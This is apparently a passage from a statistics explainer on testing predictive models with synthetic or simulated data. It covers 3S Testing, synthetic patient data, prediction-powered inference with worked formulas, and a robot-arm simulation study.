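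The generated cases contain no information that wasn't in the real test set, but they can still help because the generator can apply patterns from the whole dataset to the small group. This makes the estimate less noisy but may bias it. If a model is 80% accurate, a test on 20 real people has a standard error of 9 points, so a generator that biases the estimate by 5 points would probably still improve it. With 2,000 real people, the standard error is 0.9 points, and the same generator would make the estimate worse.

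van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on five datasets of tables, including records of incomes in the US and Covid-19 patients in Brazil. They kept a large real sample aside and used the model's accuracy on it as the true value. They compared 3S Testing with the ordinary real test set and with a statistical method that models the predictor's scores. For small groups, the synthetic estimates were generally closest to the true value.

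For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with 3S Testing and 20.3 with the real test set. Even a 12-point error would hide most differences between groups. The 20.3 is surprisingly high, because van Breugel and colleagues say they left out groups with fewer than 100 cases, and with 100 cases chance alone gives a standard error of at most 5 points. The real test set may therefore have looked worse than it should.

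The error depended heavily on the choice of generator. The table shows the average error for five racial groups in the income data, using three generators trained with the same settings.

| Group's share of the data | CTGAN | Normalizing flow | TVAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86% | 0.3 points | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| 9% | 17.6 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 |

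CTGAN, the generator van Breugel and colleagues used in their main experiments, was very accurate for four of the five groups but wrong by 17.6 points for the second largest. If the test set had about 2,100 people, as in their main experiment, about 190 of them were in this group. Testing on those real people would have given a standard error of at most 3.6 points. A user without the large reference sample would have had no easy way to tell which of the five estimates was bad.

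3S Testing can fit several generators and compare their results to show how uncertain an estimate is. In the experiments, five or ten generators gave intervals that contained the true value more often than those from bootstrapping the real test set. But all the generators are trained on the same real cases, so their estimates can be similar and share the same error.

### Predicting results in another country

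3S Testing can also estimate how well a model would perform in a population that differs from the test data. Van Breugel and colleagues trained models on American prostate cancer patients to predict who would die, then estimated the models' accuracy on British patients. They took a few features, such as age, from the British records and used a generator fitted to American patients to fill in the rest.

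| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 3S Testing | 2.3 points |
| American test set, unadjusted | 25.8 |
| American test set, resampled to match the British features | 18.0 |
| Best of three specialised methods, using full British records without outcomes | 20.1 |

This result is impressive, but the researchers had balanced both samples to contain equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived. In the original American data, only 6% died. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would estimate accuracy on the mix of British patients that doctors see.

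The method also assumes that the features it fills in depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries. When the researchers used only one British feature, this assumption failed and the estimate was worse. In a similar experiment on Covid-19 patients from the south and north of Brazil, 3S Testing again had the lowest average error. However, its estimate for one neural network was off by 17.8 points, compared with 3.3 for one of the specialised methods.

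### Later tests on patient data

In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to intensive-care records. They divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, and used 80% of each group's real records as a reference and the other 20% as a small test set. For predicting deaths in the larger of two databases, the average error in the AUC was 0.075 with the small real test sets and 0.050 with synthetic patients. Across both databases and two prediction tasks, data from their best generator gave a lower error than the small test set in 72–84% of groups. Data from one older generator did so in fewer than half of the groups in the larger database.

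However, the generators had learned from all these real records, including the 80% used as the reference. A hospital with only the small test set couldn't fit such a generator, and one with all the records could test its model on them directly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that synthetic patients can make up for missing real ones.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested a model that detects Covid-19 in single images, or slices, from chest CT scans. They measured its performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. In groups with fewer than 1,500 real test slices, the average error in the MCC was 0.081 with synthetic images and 0.183 with real ones. In larger groups, it was 0.178 with synthetic images and 0.070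 with real ones.

The small test set had 16,761 slices from 187 patients, or about 90 per patient, so 1,500 slices come from only about 17 patients. About 70% of the patients in the combined reference and test data also supplied training images for the generator.

### What a generator inherits

Suppose all the city's foggy pictures from level cameras come from three nights on one street. A generator fitted to them could produce a million foggy pictures, but it would have learned about fog from only those three nights. Counting the pictures as a million independent cases would make the margin of error almost zero. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) reviews evidence that standard calculations on generated data give badly calibrated confidence intervals because they ignore the uncertainty in the generator. Researchers have developed corrections, but no correction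 can provide information about fog on other streets.

A generator that copies its data faithfully also copies any bias in them. If a hospital underdiagnoses a disease in women because its doctors overlook the symptoms, the synthetic records for women will also show too few diagnoses. Ibrahim and colleagues, who worked on the intensive-care records, say that generators also tend to smooth their training data, keeping the common patterns and averaging out the rare ones. Someone testing a model on a small group may need those rare patterns.

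Comparing generated cases with the real ones used to fit the generator is a poor check. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) recommends fitting the generator to half of the real data and comparing its output with the other half. For each generated case from the rarer class, the analyst finds the most similar real case in the unused half and checks whether that real case belongs to the same class. A conventional check that reused the fitting data underestimated the share of invalid cases in 96–99% of the paper's comparisons. But splitting the data leaves half as many real cases to fit the generator, which is a serious drawback for a group that was already too small.

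### Correcting simulated results with real ones

The methods described so far rely on the synthetic results being right. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses some real results to estimate the average error in the synthetic ones, then corrects for it. It suits tests of robots and cars, where a simulated trial costs much less than a real one.

The tester draws a large random sample of cases and simulates all of them, then chooses n at random to run for real as well. Write Yᵢ for the real outcome of one of these n cases and fᵢ for its simulated outcome. Another N cases have only a simulated outcome, fⱼ. As *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) writes it, the estimate of average real performance is

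μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − λfᵢ) + (1/N) Σ λfⱼ,

where λ is the weight given to the simulations, usually between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 real trials. Simulated versions of those trials succeed 78% of the time, and a very large number of other simulations succeed 82% of the time. With λ = 1, the estimate is 80 − 78 + 82 = 84%. It is higher than 80% because the 100 real trials were apparently slightly harder than usual. If the simulator overstates the success rate by 10 points on every task, both simulated averages rise by 10 and the error cancels.

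The variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = Var(Y − λf)/n + λ² · Var(f)/N.

More simulations shrink the second term towards zero but do nothing to the first, which depends on the real trials. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point about having plenty of predictions. With unlimited simulation, the best weight is λ = r · σ_Y/σ_f, where r is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same case and σ_Y and σ_f are their standard deviations. The variance is then

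Var(μ̂) = (1 − r²) · σ_Y²/n.

With 100 real trials and 80% success, the real results alone have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4.0 points. If r = 0.7 and the two outcomes have about the same variance, the best λ is 0.7. The estimate becomes 80 + 0.7 × (82 − 78) = 82.8%, with a standard error of 4.0 × √(1 − 0.49), or about 2.9 points. Real results alone would need 100/0.51, or about 196 trials, to reach that precision. The table gives results for other correlations.

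| Correlation r | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | Equivalent number of real trials, best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.7 points | 4.0 points | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 526 |

When r = 0, the best weight for the simulations is zero, so they don't improve the estimate. Giving them full weight would make the estimate worse than using the real trials alone. Most of the gain comes from a modest number of simulations. With r = 0.7, 1,000 extra simulations are enough to reduce the standard error to 3.0 points.

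The correlation measures how closely the simulator's scores follow real results from trial to trial, which is different from its average accuracy. If the scores are always 20 points too high, the correlation is still perfect, and PPI removes the bias completely. But a simulator that predicts the right overall success rate without predicting which trials will fail has a correlation of zero, so it adds nothing to the combined estimate.

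In practice, the tester has to estimate λ from the trials. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced this weighting, describes the resulting estimate as never worse than using the real data alone, which is true for large samples. With few real trials, even a useless simulator's results will usually correlate somewhat with the real ones by chance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when the tester uses the same data to choose λ and to estimate the variance in the usual way, the estimated variance is always lower than that of the real data alone, so the calculation would show a gain even when there isn't one.

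### Testing a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used PPI to test a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital copy of each from a single photograph. They ran extra simulations with up to about 2,100 digital objects from an existing collection. Each result combined 60 paired real and simulated tests with the extra simulations, and they repeated the analysis on 100 random selections of the real data.

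They tested two control systems. One was trained only to pick up a tomato, and the other was π0, a general-purpose robot model they had trained further on seven objects. Each attempt earned partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

| Control system | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato system | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
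| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato system, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 points to 16. The formula for the best λ suggests that a correlation of 0.72 could save about half of the real trials. Badithela and colleagues saved less, partly because they used λ = 1 and partly because they chose more cautious intervals that remain valid for small samples.

The correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05 when one starting position was left out. That position was harder than the other three both in reality and in simulation, and this difference apparently accounted for most of the correlation. For the three easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict which objects the robot would drop. So a high correlation on a varied set of tasks doesn't mean that simulation will help with a narrower set, even with the same robot and simulator.

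Small random differences between trials also lower the correlation. To reduce this effect, the researchers simulated 20 slightly different placements of the object for each real starting position and averaged the scores. The extra simulations take only computer time.

The weakest part of the experiment is the source of the extra objects. PPI assumes that the paired cases and the extra simulations come from the same distribution, but the paired objects were toys from the laboratory and the extra ones came from an online collection. Badithela and colleagues removed digital objects with no real counterpart, such as plates, and say that no large collection of matched real and digital objects exists yet. If the remaining digital objects are 5 points easier to pick up in simulation than the toys, then with λ = 1 the estimate for the toys will be 5 points too high, however many trials the researchers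 run, and the confidence interval won't account for this error.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a similar procedure for robots doing delicate tasks, using simulated scenes reconstructed from images of real ones. All the scenes come from one distribution, and those tested in the real world are chosen at random, as PPI requires.

### Why a correct average isn't enough

PPI corrects the simulator only for the setting that the real trials came from. A hundred real trials with toys on one laboratory table don't show how the robot would handle wet dishes in a home. If the city runs its paired tests in July, the correction won't cover the simulator's errors in winter fog. A generator fitted to July pictures has the same limitation, as do frequencies taken from a July record.

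The average can also be right when the results for the separate conditions are wrong. Suppose a simulator gives the roadside model these error rates:

| Condition | Frequency | Real error rate | Simulated error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, level | 85.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Clear, tilted | 9.5% | 6% | 3% |
| Fog, level | 4.5% | 10% | 16% |
| Fog, tilted | 0.5% | 30% | 30% |

Both sets of error rates average 4.6%, so PPI would make almost no correction. But in the simulator, tilting a camera in clear weather makes the model slightly better, when it really makes it worse. An engineer who relied on the simulated results might decide not to straighten the poles.

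The city needs paired real and simulated results within each condition to check the separate effects. A random sample contains few pictures of the rarer conditions, so the city could collect those deliberately. It could then correct the simulated error rate for each condition using real results from that condition, and weight the corrected rates as before.
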